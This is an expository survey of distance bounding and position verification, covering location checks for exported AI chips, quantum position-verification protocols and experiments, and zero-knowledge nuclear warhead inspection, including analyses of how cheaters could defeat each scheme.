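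Sound is the worst medium for distance bounding because it is about a million times slower than light, so a cheat can relay an ultrasonic challenge by radio and make a distant device seem close. A secure protocol should use radio or light and exchange very short single bits. Avoine and colleagues say that building such a channel is still an open research question.

### Proving that one is far away

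Everything so far concerns proving that a prover is near. A prover can seem farther away than it is by waiting before it answers. If a verifier would accept an honest prover 500 kilometres away whose replies arrive after 3.3 milliseconds, a prover in the next room can send the same replies, timed to arrive at the same moment. By the argument about the two halls, the verifier must treat both provers alike.

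A lower limit on distance therefore needs a physical assumption. One proposal assumes that the device has a small, known amount of memory and some code that its owner cannot change. Right after each challenge, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory. The device must reply before the last of this data overwrites its answer, so it cannot delay. It must also prove that it stored the random data, which shows that it did not keep the answer instead. This works for a simple device that gets no outside help during the exchange and that the prover cannot modify, for example by adding a memory chip.

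A verifier can establish a claim such as "this chip is not in that country" only indirectly, by showing that the chip is near somewhere else. Suppose the verifier's server is 800 kilometres from the forbidden country. If the timing shows that a chip is within 600 kilometres of the server, the chip is outside the country. But if an honest chip is 200 kilometres from the server and its replies take 9 milliseconds because they pass through slow internet equipment, the timing shows only that the chip is within 1,350 kilometres. That range includes part of the country, so the test can't establish whether the chip is there.

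So a late reply never proves that a chip is in the forbidden country, and a smuggler can produce one at will. Each chip must instead prove regularly that it is near an approved place, and face a penalty if it fails. Honest owners with bad connections or chips in storage will sometimes fail.

Combining several nearness tests can locate a chip more precisely. Avoine and colleagues explain that a chip surrounded by three verifiers cannot claim another position inside their triangle without seeming closer to at least one of them than it really is. This guarantee assumes that one device gives all the answers, so it does not hold if cheaters cooperate from several places.

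### Landmark servers for AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but press reports estimate that smugglers moved about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate delay-based location as one of the more promising countermeasures. Trusted "landmark" servers at known locations send challenges to a chip over the internet, the chip signs its replies, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each landmark. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip's firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would miss a chip that disappears during shipping.

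This is distance bounding on a much coarser scale. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so 1 millisecond of slack in the round-trip time allows a relay over about 100 kilometres to go undetected. A chip that signs its replies takes longer to answer than a circuit that compares two bits. The owner's operating system, network card and internet provider then add variable delays. But the verifier usually wants to know only the country, so an error of 200 kilometres is often tolerable.

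Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to evade the system. An owner could lengthen the delay by routing traffic indirectly. This would mislead a verifier that estimates position from the delay, but it can't help a chip pass a test of nearness. Unused fibre and fast connections are a more serious problem, because a cheat with a private line can respond as quickly from far away as an honest chip can over the ordinary internet. The cheat could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. Placing landmarks closer together would help against the private line, but not against a hijacked landmark.

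Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which times communication with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The software is optional, so an owner who doesn't want Nvidia to find a chip can choose not to install it.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. It doesn't specify a technique, only that it be "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald's September paper mentions no later vote. A November paper still describes what the bill "would require", so it had apparently not become law by then.

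### How much relay can honest delay hide?

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues at Texas A&M University, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio into the same package as the AI chip. A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. A verifier would time the chip's replies through this cell, so the signals would never pass through the owner's computers.

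The verifier has to accept slow honest replies. Call the slowest round trip it accepts T and the fastest honest one Tₘᵢₙ. An attacker who moves the chip abroad and relays its traffic over d kilometres of fibre adds 2d/c_f to each round trip, where c_f is the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second. The relay goes unnoticed if Tₘᵢₙ + 2d/c_f ≤ T, so the longest relay that honest delay can hide is

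d = c_f(T − Tₘᵢₙ)/2.

Rajaraman and colleagues set T so that 99.9 per cent of honest rounds pass, and simulated 20,000 rounds on each of two kinds of cell. The first offers "default 5G", the service that most public cells provide. The second, which their own design uses, offers a 5G service for industrial machinery that lets devices transmit more often.

| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold T | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
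| Honest spread T − Tₘᵢₙ | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Longest hidden relay by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which the simulated verifier rejected every relayed round | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The formula and the simulation differ greatly for default 5G, partly because the formula treats every relayed round as starting out as fast as the fastest honest one. The figure of 3,928 kilometres depends on the 2 fastest of 20,000 honest rounds. Measuring from the first percentile instead gives a spread of 29.15 milliseconds, or 2,915 kilometres. Most relayed rounds start out even slower, so they exceed the threshold with less added delay.

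The formula also adds the relay's delay directly to the round trip, which is wrong for default 5G. A device can transmit only in certain time slots, which occur every 10 milliseconds in the simulated cell. Delaying a reply by a few milliseconds often makes no difference, because the device still sends it in the same slot. At 750 kilometres the fibre adds 7.5 milliseconds, but the median round trip rises by less than 1. At 1,000 kilometres the verifier rejects only 0.4 per cent of rounds. Replies that miss their slot wait for a later one, and at 2,000 kilometres the median has risen by 21.7 milliseconds, slightly more than the 20 that the fibre adds.

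In the 5G CATS cell, slots come every 1.25 milliseconds and can absorb much less delay. The median stays within 0.25 milliseconds of the delay the fibre alone would add, and the two distances nearly agree. The verifier rejects about 99 per cent of rounds at 250 kilometres and all of them at 300 kilometres and beyond.

Neither figure is a guarantee. The simulated relay was passive, adding the same delay to every message, and a real attacker might do better, so 3,928 kilometres is the more cautious figure to plan with for default 5G. The formula also assumes a relay through fibre. Microwave links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so 2.60 milliseconds would allow a relay over about 390 kilometres instead of 260.

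However, the verifier can use many rounds. An honest chip fails about one round in 1,000, so Rajaraman and colleagues flag a chip that fails 9 or more of its last 1,000. A relay of 150 kilometres fails 27 per cent of rounds. When the researchers replayed the simulated rounds, this test flagged none of 20 honest chips, 14 of 20 relayed over 50 kilometres, and all 20 relayed over 100. Repetition therefore reduces the distance that a steady relay can hide to well below 260 kilometres.

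They also considered what should happen when a chip fails a round. If a chip erased its key after one slow reply, 11 of the 20 honest chips on their own design would have disabled themselves within 1,000 rounds. They instead suggest short-lived permits to compute, which the verifier renews after each passed round. An honest chip that fails once then loses at most one permit period.

These results come from simulations of a single chip 300 metres from the antenna, with no other traffic, so results could be worse in a busy cell. The simulator lacked two features of the industrial service that would shorten the round trip. An attacker could set up a fake cell that broadcasts the identity of an approved one. To guard against this, the verifier would compare the cell named in the chip's reply with the phone company's own records, but Rajaraman and colleagues have not simulated this check.

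Setting the threshold T is another problem. The verifier has to learn how long honest replies take at each site, and the owner could slow the replies during this learning period to get a looser threshold. Rajaraman and colleagues say preventing this is an open question.

### What the timing locates

Distance bounding measures the distance to whatever calculates the answers, and it recognises the prover only by its key. Hancke and Kuhn write in their poster that such a protocol locates "the communication partner holding that secret". An operator who extracts the key from the server can copy it into a small device, leave the device near the gatehouse and ship the server abroad. The device would pass all the timing checks, and the protocol would correctly measure the distance to the device.

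Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to avoid using a stored key. They run a program in which many parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint, much like the responses of a physically unclonable function. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its fingerprints for a list of secret starting values, and the verifier would check later runs against those records. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

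The tests were small, and the fingerprints might change with age or temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so an attacker who makes the program 1 per cent faster gains 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Tee and Happel mention this risk, and also that the scheme fails if someone can simulate the chip quickly enough. A fingerprint may therefore be useful for checking which chip is answering, but the long calculation is a poor way to measure distance.

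Another approach, suggested by Avellar and Grunewald, is for officials to choose chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This is a very slow form of distance bounding in which the answer is a physical object, so nobody can relay it over a cable. But a chip can cross a continent by air within the deadline, and staff would have to check that it is the right chip and not a replica with a copied serial number.

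With the faster protocols, the verifier has to assume that the key stays with the rest of the chip. For this reason, Rajaraman and colleagues put the radio, the key and the circuit that permits computation in one package, and assume that nobody can take it apart. If the operator can cut out the part that holds the key, a perfect run of the protocol shows only that this part is still in the hall.

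## Proving location when provers collude

An operator who copies a chip's key into several cooperating devices can fool three verifiers that surround the chip's claimed location. Position verification is meant to prevent this by having several verifiers at known points check that someone is at the claimed location, even if any number of cheaters elsewhere cooperate.

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that verifiers cannot securely confirm a prover's location against colluding cheaters under the usual assumptions, which the paper calls the Vanilla model. In this model, the verifiers surround the claimed spot, time every message and share a private channel. Messages travel at the speed of light, either in all directions or in a beam. The cheaters also share a private channel, may use identical copies of one device, and can stand anywhere except the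 claimed spot. The prover shares no secret with the verifiers, because Chandran and colleagues wanted location to be the only credential.

### Two cheaters on a line

Suppose the verifier now has two gatehouses, one 60 metres west and one 60 metres east of the spot where the server that calculates the hall's power is supposed to be. The operator has shipped the server abroad and hidden two radios, one 30 metres west of that spot and one 30 metres east. Light covers 30 metres in about 100 nanoseconds. Each gatehouse sends a random challenge, timed so that the two challenges meet at the spot at time 0, and expects an answer that depends on both.

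1. At −100 nanoseconds, each radio receives the challenge from its nearer gatehouse. It keeps one copy and sends another to its partner.
2. At +100 nanoseconds, the copies arrive. Both radios now have both challenges, and each works out the answer.
3. Each radio sends the answer to its nearer gatehouse, where it arrives at +200 nanoseconds.

A real server at the old spot would have answered at time 0, and its answer would also have reached both gatehouses at +200 nanoseconds.

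The attack works whatever the distances are. Let α be the time light takes between the claimed spot and each cheater, and T the time it takes between the spot and a gatehouse. Each cheater has both challenges α later than an honest prover would, but is α closer to a gatehouse, so its answer arrives after α + (T − α) = T, just as an honest prover's would. If the protocol has more rounds, each cheater runs a copy of the honest prover, always α behind. If the honest prover would pick random numbers, the cheaters agree on them beforehand.

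In three dimensions, Chandran and colleagues place a cheater between the claimed spot and each verifier, with all the cheaters at the same distance from the spot. Each cheater forwards what it hears with a short delay, so that every message reaches all the cheaters exactly α after it would have reached the spot. The verifiers then receive the same messages at the same times as they would from an honest prover, so the argument about the two halls applies.

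Setting a harder puzzle does not help the verifiers, because each cheater can do the honest prover's calculation on the same inputs. The impossibility proof holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the cheaters have no more than the honest prover. At most, a puzzle that needs a powerful computer forces the operator to buy two of them instead of one. Chandran and colleagues also found attacks on earlier schemes with hidden verifiers. These attacks work in common settings where the prover learns whether it has passed.

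### Two escapes from the impossibility

Chandran and colleagues offer one way out, which is to assume that the cheaters can store only a limited amount of data. On a line, their protocol works roughly like this:

1. The gatehouses privately agree on a short random key, which might specify 100 positions in a much longer string.
2. The west gatehouse broadcasts a random string so long and so fast that nobody can record all of it. It notes the 100 chosen bits as they go out, so it does not have to store the string either.
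3. The east gatehouse sends the key, timed to meet the string at the server's spot.
4. An honest server reads the 100 bits as the string passes and sends them to the west gatehouse.

A cheater to the west sees the string before the key arrives, so it must decide what to store without knowing which bits matter. A cheater to the east has the key early but sees the string too late to send anything about it back to the west gatehouse on time. If the western cheater stores half the bits and guesses the others, it gets each requested bit right with probability 3/4. The chance of getting all 100 right is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The proof also covers cheaters who store a summary of the string instead of individual bits, and it assumes a limit on their combined storage, however many of them there are.

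Chandran and colleagues think the assumption is plausible if the verifiers broadcast on several frequencies at once. But a later paper with some of the same authors, *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010), calls the setting "relatively hard to justify in practice". In the server hall, the operator could install as many recorders as it could afford, and the verifier would have to broadcast faster than all of them together could record.

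The other way around the problem is to give every potential prover a tamper-proof device in advance, containing a secret that nobody can copy. Only one device could then give valid answers, so ordinary distance bounding would work. Chandran and colleagues mention this but do not pursue it, because location would no longer be the only credential. For the server hall, this assumes that the owner cannot extract the chip's key, which the attacks on protected processors make doubtful.

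### Messages that nobody can copy

The attack on the line works because each cheater can keep a challenge and also send it on. Quantum physics rules this out for some messages.

A qubit is the basic unit of quantum information. A single photon can carry one in its polarisation, the direction in which its light vibrates. To encode a bit x, the sender chooses one of two bases, upright or diagonal. In the upright basis, a horizontal photon means 0 and a vertical one means 1. In the diagonal basis, the two slanting directions represent 0 and 1. Measuring the photon in the right basis gives x, while measuring it in the wrong basis gives a random result and destroys the information. No machine can copy a qubit in an unknown state, which is called the no-cloning principle.

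The simplest quantum protocol, which Buhrman and colleagues analyse, uses these four kinds of photon. The west gatehouse sends the photon and the east gatehouse sends the name of the basis, timed so that both reach the server's spot at time 0. An honest server measures the photon in that basis and immediately sends x to both gatehouses.

If the western radio keeps the photon until the basis arrives, it can answer the west gatehouse on time, but its result reaches the east gatehouse at +400 nanoseconds instead of +200. If it sends the photon to its partner, the west gatehouse gets its answer late. If it measures at once in a random basis, the cheaters pass with probability 3/4, because the basis is right half the time and a random result is right in half of the other cases. Buhrman and colleagues prove that cheaters with no shared entanglement, a special link between separate particles, pass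 a round with probability at most about 0.89. About 380 rounds would then reduce their chance of passing every round below 2⁻⁶⁴.

Lost photons make cheating easier. Ordinary optical fibre loses about half its photons over 15 kilometres, so a distant verifier has to tolerate missing answers. Cheaters could then measure in a random basis and avoid ever giving a wrong answer by claiming that the photon never arrived whenever they had guessed the wrong basis. In newer protocols, the prover first reports whether the photon arrived and only then learns the basis. *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution* (2026) describes a version that tolerates any amount of loss and remains secure against cheaters with limited entanglement.

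### How entanglement defeats the protocol

Two particles can be entangled, meaning that their joint state links them even when they are far apart. If two people each hold one particle of the most strongly entangled kind of pair and measure in the same basis, they get the same random bit. Such pairs allow quantum teleportation, which moves a qubit's state from one place to another without sending a particle that carries it. The sender measures the qubit jointly with their half of the pair and gets one of four results. The receiver's half immediately takes on the qubit's state, altered in a way that depends on the result. The receiver cannot undo the alteration until the result arrives in an ordinary message, so teleportation does not transmit information faster than light.

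One shared pair per round is enough for the two radios to defeat the simple protocol every time:

1. At −100 nanoseconds, the western radio teleports the photon's state to its partner and notes which of the four results it got.
2. The eastern radio already knows the basis, so it measures its particle at once and gets a bit. This is either x or the opposite of x.
3. The radios swap what they know. Two of the four alterations flip the bit, and the basis determines which two.
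4. At +100 nanoseconds, both radios can work out x, and they send it to the gatehouses on time.

Buhrman and colleagues went much further and showed that cheaters with enough entanglement can break every position-verification scheme, including those with many rounds. In their attack, which builds on work by the physicist Lev Vaidman, the cheaters teleport states back and forth many times without waiting for each other's results. A single exchange of ordinary messages then lets them correct all the changes that teleportation made to the states. Together, they can do at a distance whatever the honest prover would have done in one place.

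Their attack needs an amount of entanglement that grows doubly exponentially with the number of qubits in the protocol. Salman Beigi and Robert König soon reduced this to exponential growth. In their method, the provers share many entangled pairs, called ports, and one prover teleports the state unaltered into one of them. The other prover doesn't yet know which port holds the state, so it performs the honest prover's operation on all of them and discards the wrong ones when the first prover's message arrives.

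A verifier wants to know the least entanglement that cheaters need, but the best proven minimum is far below the amount known to be enough. May's book *Entanglement cost in non-local quantum computation* (2026) reports that the known general attack uses up to 2^(αn) entangled pairs for inputs of n qubits, where α is a constant, while the best proven minimum for any operation grows only in proportion to n. Nobody knows whether attacks that use far less entanglement exist. For a popular family of protocols in which the basis depends on long strings from both verifiers, May says that the best proven minimum, allowing for noise, is only logarithmic in the length of the strings. He suggests counting the cheaters' quantum operations instead, because the proven minimum number of operations grows in proportion to that length even with noise.

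Hasegawa and May (2026), in *Scrambling leads to entanglement cost in NLQC*, proved that a reversible quantum operation forces cheaters to use entanglement if, and only if, it scrambles information. An operation scrambles information if it spreads what was in one input across both outputs, so that neither output alone contains it. Their measure of scrambling also gives a minimum amount of entanglement that cheaters need. Most earlier bounds applied only to specially constructed operations, so this gives designers a more general way to tell whether an operation is worth using. However, the minimum still cannot exceed n for inputs of n qubits each.

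### A test with untrusted devices

The simple quantum protocol also relies on equipment that works correctly. If a faulty source sends two identical photons instead of one, a cheater can keep one and forward the other. A device-independent protocol avoids this reliance by drawing conclusions from the measured results, without assuming how the quantum devices work inside.

It does so with a Bell test, a game in which two separated players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. If both receive 1, they win by giving different replies. Otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. Suppose the players agree in advance how each will reply to 0 and to 1. To win whenever at least one of them receives 0, all four planned replies must be the same, but then they lose when both receive 1. Any plan therefore fails for at least one of the four equally likely pairs of bits, so players without entanglement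 win at most 75 per cent of the time. Players with entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time. A win rate above 75 per cent therefore shows that the players are using entanglement, no matter who built the equipment.

In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, preprint, January 2026, revised August), one verifier and the prover play a game of this type. The prover's question depends on random bits from both verifiers, and its reply has to reach both. Cheaters on either side of the claimed location would need two separate parties to match the verifier's results equally well, and physics strictly limits how far they can do this.

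The team ran the protocol at a building of NIST, the US standards institute. Two verifier stations, A and B, stood 195.1 metres apart, with the prover almost on the line between them, 92.8 metres from B. Each trial went as follows:

1. Station A tried to create a pair of entangled photons. It kept one in a loop of fibre and sent the other to the prover.
2. Each station sent the prover a random bit by cable. The two bits arrived within about 3 nanoseconds of each other.
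3. A simple circuit at the prover checked whether the bits were equal or different, and this selected one of two angles for measuring the photon's polarisation.
4. The prover's detector clicked or did not, and the prover sent this result back to both stations. At nearly the same moment, A measured its own photon at an angle it had chosen at random.

The equipment ran about 250,000 trials a second. A source like this one produces a pair in only about one trial in 350, so each trial gives very little evidence. The team gave each trial a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for any cheaters of the kind considered. They multiplied the scores of all the trials in an instance, which is one complete run of the protocol, and passed the prover if the product reached 2⁶⁴. For cheaters, the product also averages at most 1, so their chance of reaching 2⁶⁴ is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, which is the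 protocol's soundness. An honest prover reaches the threshold in 30 million trials if its product grows by an average of about 1.5 parts per million per trial.

| Cheaters ruled out | Trials per instance | Instances | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entanglement shared before a trial | 30 million (2 minutes) | 232 | 224 |
| Very weak entanglement shared before a trial | 60 million (4 minutes) | 103 | 102 |

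The team aimed for an honest prover to pass about 97.7 per cent of the time, and the 9 failures in 335 instances are consistent with that target. The team collected the data on two days in autumn 2024 and locked it away before the analysis.

### How small the region is

Verifiers can also learn something about colluding cheaters from ordinary timing signals. Without delays, both cheaters must be on the 195.1-metre line between the stations, so the best classical protocol shows that somebody is on that line. The quantum region is 2.47 times shorter, or about 79 metres. Real equipment causes delays, partly because signals in the cables travelled at 86 per cent of the speed of light. A classical protocol with the same delays would confine cheaters only to a rugby-ball-shaped region that includes both stations. The volume of the quantum region is 4.53 times smaller.

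The Bell test removes the need to assume that the verifiers are dealing with a single prover, but it does not make the timing more precise. The quantum region is the same one that classical timing would give under that assumption. Delays therefore limit the quantum protocol just as they limit distance bounding, and a cheater who responds faster than the honest prover can still pass from some distance away. Kavuri and colleagues allow for this by calculating their region as if cheaters responded with no delay. They expect that custom circuits could bring the total delay below 30 nanoseconds, which would shrink the region to the size of a large room or a single building.

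### The limit on the cheaters' entanglement

The experiment shows that the protocol works against weak cheaters, but its main weakness is how little entanglement it allows them. Kavuri and colleagues measure entanglement on a scale where a perfect pair scores 1. In the four-minute instances, they rule out cheaters whose average is at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ per trial. The state from their source scores about 2 × 10⁻³, roughly 250 times as much. They also describe an attack that breaks the protocol as they ran it, using two pairs of that quality per trial. An operator who bought the same equipment as the verifiers, and could keep the particles ready on both sides of the hall, could in principle fake its location.

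The team's remedy is to make the verifiers' challenges longer and have the prover combine them in a more complicated way. With 229 bits per challenge instead of 1, and six times as many trials, cheaters would need at least one three-level quantum particle per trial, for entanglement or communication. With 999 bits, cheaters with fewer than 8 qubits would need more than 120 quantum operations. The honest prover still measures one photon. But the proven protection grows slowly, covering about log₂(l)/2 qubits of entanglement for challenges of l bits. Each extra qubit therefore requires challenges four times as long, and protecting against 20 more would require challenges about a trillion times longer. The real protection may be better than this, but nobody has proved it.

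### Challenges at random times

Two theory papers from autumn 2026 approach the problem differently. In *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026), the prover stores a qubit. At a random moment, one of the two verifiers, chosen at random, asks for it back, and the prover returns it at once.

The two radios can still cheat, but they now need much more entanglement. The western radio holds the qubit until it is clear that the west gatehouse has not asked for it, then teleports the qubit to its partner in case the east gatehouse has. Since a request might come at any moment, the radios have to keep doing this, and each teleportation uses up a shared entangled pair. The honest prover does nothing until the request comes. Behera and Goyal call this difference "I sleep, you work".

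Behera and Goyal prove that if time is perfectly continuous, so that a message could arrive at infinitely many possible moments, no finite amount of entanglement is enough for cheaters. This does not contradict Buhrman and colleagues, whose general attack assumes a finite number of possible arrival times. Real clocks can distinguish only finitely many moments, so the general attack applies again. But if each round has s possible moments, the quantum storage cheaters need grows in proportion to s, while the honest prover's stays almost the same, so better clocks increase the verifiers' advantage. According to Behera and Goyal, earlier schemes that did not rely on an idealised hash function required at least as many resources from the honest parties as cheaters had been proven to need.

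There are three main limitations. First, the proof assumes that the cheaters exchange only ordinary messages during the protocol. It depends on their entanglement running out, and they might replenish it if they could send each other fresh quantum particles. An operator with an optical fibre across its own site might well be able to do this. Second, in more than one dimension, the verifiers have to be able to move to suit the claimed location, although this may matter less for one fixed hall. Third, the theorem guarantees only that each round multiplies the cheaters' chance of success by about 1 − 10⁻⁷, so getting it below 2⁻⁶⁴ takes more than 440 million rounds, or about five days at a thousand rounds a second. This figure comes from the proof technique, and the protocol itself may be much stronger.

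### Verifiers without quantum equipment

*Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) moves all the quantum equipment to the prover's site. Two devices some distance apart in the same data centre share entangled particles and play the Bell game together. Each verifier sends each device a random string. Each device hashes its strings into a question, measures its particle and sends the reply to every verifier. The verifiers check that the score is high and that they all received the same replies.

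Cheaters outside the data centre cannot both score well and give consistent replies. If they win a fraction ω of the games, their replies must disagree in at least (8/9)(ω − 3/4)² of the rounds. At the best possible score of about 0.854, that is nearly 1 per cent, which the verifiers can detect if honest devices disagree less often. No photon has to travel between the data centre and the verifiers, so loss over long distances is no longer a problem. The devices need only the kind of equipment laboratories already use for Bell tests, though nobody seems to have run this protocol yet.

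Where the verifiers stand can determine whether colluding provers succeed. Kon and colleagues describe a three-device game in which one device's correct reply follows from the questions and the other two replies. In one arrangement, cheaters beside the verifiers can overhear those two replies and work out the third in time, so the verifiers accept a device that is not there. Moving the verifiers around the circle prevents this.

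The security proof treats the hash function as a perfectly random table that cheaters can consult only a limited number of times. Limits on computing power therefore help quantum verifiers, although they don't help classical ones. But a real hash function is a public program, so the general attack of Buhrman and colleagues still works in principle for cheaters with enough entanglement. Kon and colleagues leave open exactly how processing delays and errors in the verifiers' clocks would change the rules for placing the equipment.

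### What a pass establishes

Device independence removes the need to trust the photon source and the quantum measuring equipment, but the verifiers in the NIST experiment still have to trust their classical equipment. Kavuri and colleagues assume secure computers, accurate clocks, correctly surveyed station positions and random challenges that the cheaters cannot predict. They also assume that nobody has broken into the stations and that the measuring station does not leak signals. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the result can be invalid. For example, if a station's recorder stamps replies 100 nanoseconds too early, a prover 15 metres too far away will look close enough. In the server hall, the gatehouses stand next to the operator's premises, perhaps for years, so they would need the same protection as the meter.

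If all these assumptions hold and the cheaters' entanglement is within the limit, a pass shows that some device inside the region measured a quantum particle in a way that depended on both challenges. A pass does not identify the device or, as with distance bounding, show what else is in the region.

Buhrman and colleagues extend their protocols to authenticate messages, as do Behera and Goyal. Within the limits of their models, the verifiers can then be confident that a message came from the claimed place, which amounts to a signature based on location instead of a key. A meter with such a device could show that its reading was sent from the hall, but like any other signature, this would not show that the reading is true.

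## Inspection equipment on the other party's premises

The meter that measures the server hall's power is in the operator's building. The verifier cannot be sure that a meter supplied by the operator reports the true load. But if the verifier supplies it, the operator cannot be sure that it only measures power, because it might contain a microphone or a hidden radio.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this dilemma for decades because warheads and the plants that make them contain secrets. In their terms, authentication means convincing the inspector that a device gives true results, and certification means convincing the host, the party being inspected, that the device reveals nothing else. The two aims conflict because the more a host handles a device to check it, the more opportunity the host has to alter it.

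### Sharing a device between two parties

One response is joint custody, in which neither party can reach the equipment alone. Both put their own locks and seals on its cabinet, and each watches while the other works on the equipment. Host staff also accompany inspectors throughout their visits, which Baker and colleagues say has been done in nuclear arms control for several decades. Joint custody protects a device only from the day custody begins, so the parties also need to know that nobody altered the device beforehand.

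Random selection helps detect altered meters. Suppose the operator of the hall supplies ten identical meters. The verifier picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the operator has altered one of the ten, there is a 9 in 10 chance that the verifier takes that one apart. When the verifier supplies the meters, the operator picks. The method works only if taking a meter apart reveals the alteration, which is hard to guarantee for electronics. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities that manufacturers add to the silicon. The change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

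A device that runs between inspectors' visits can also sign its data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses tamper-evident cameras at nuclear sites. If a device signs its data without encrypting them, the host can read every message before it leaves, and the inspector can check whether the host has changed it.

A malicious meter could still leak the host's data through its signatures. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one reading has many valid signatures. The meter could keep trying random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of stolen data. This would take about 256 tries, and the result would look like any other signature. The host can prevent this by requiring a scheme with only one valid signature for each message.

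Signed data do not help if the host cannot let the inspector see the measurement. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past arms control treaties dealt with missiles and bombers instead of warheads, and had no reliable way to verify that states had dismantled warheads. To tell a real warhead from a dummy, inspectors have to measure something like its radiation, which can reveal the design. An information barrier is a device that analyses the secret measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Cankaya describes two. CIVET runs jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a radiation spectrum.

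Both sides have to trust the electronics inside an information barrier. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to authenticate and certify. Cankaya judges that three decades of work on electronics that both sides can trust have succeeded only for extremely simple chips.

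### A warhead test that never records the secret

As an alternative, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) proposes arranging the measurement so that the secret never appears in the data and no barrier is needed to hide it.

The inspector wants to know whether a test item is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. As in X-ray imaging, a beam is aimed at each object, and a row of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that get through. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so bubbles from separate exposures add up. The detectors contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with.

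Call the number of bubbles that detector i collects with no object in the way N, and the number it collects behind a genuine warhead Wᵢ. The host must keep Wᵢ secret. A round goes as follows:

1. Preloading. With the inspector out of the room, the host exposes two sets of detectors to neutrons until detector i in each set holds about N − Wᵢ bubbles. This pattern is the complement of the warhead's image. The host covers the detectors so that nobody can see the bubbles.
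2. Random choice. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test item.
3. Exposure. Both objects receive the same agreed dose of neutrons.
4. Counting. If the test item is genuine, detector i now holds about (N − Wᵢ) + Wᵢ = N bubbles. Every detector shows the same count, whatever the warhead looks like inside.

Suppose N is 1,200 and a dense part of the warhead lets through only enough neutrons to produce 500 bubbles. The host preloads the detector behind that part with 700. If a fake lets through enough neutrons for 600, the detector ends with 1,300 bubbles instead of 1,200, and the inspector can tell that the item is fake.

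The host could instead preload 600 bubbles in one set, to suit the fake. But if the inspector puts that set behind the reference warhead, the count there is 1,100, and the fake, with the other set, still shows 1,300. The host has to guess the inspector's choice and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, so Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round. A wrong guess also reveals some secret information about the objects through the uneven counts.

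The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. Bubble counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance, a measure of scatter, equals their average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so a preload averaging 700 plus an exposure averaging 500 has the same distribution as a single exposure averaging 1,200 with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have produced such data alone, which is the usual test for zero knowledge. But if the host placed exactly 700 bubbles each time, the total would still average 1,200 while its variance would be only 500. An inspector who saw enough items could work out the secret number from the scatter.

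### The laboratory test with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The team used two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead and hid them under an aluminium hood. Seven detectors stood about 110 centimetres from a neutron source. The team added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to get an N of 1,191.

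They then tested an identical arrangement and four fakes, using preloads made for the original. The score in this table adds up how far each of the seven detectors' readings was from N, relative to the expected noise. A genuine item should score about 7 on average.

| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.60 | 47% |
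| Cubes swapped left to right | 453.35 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 1.3% |

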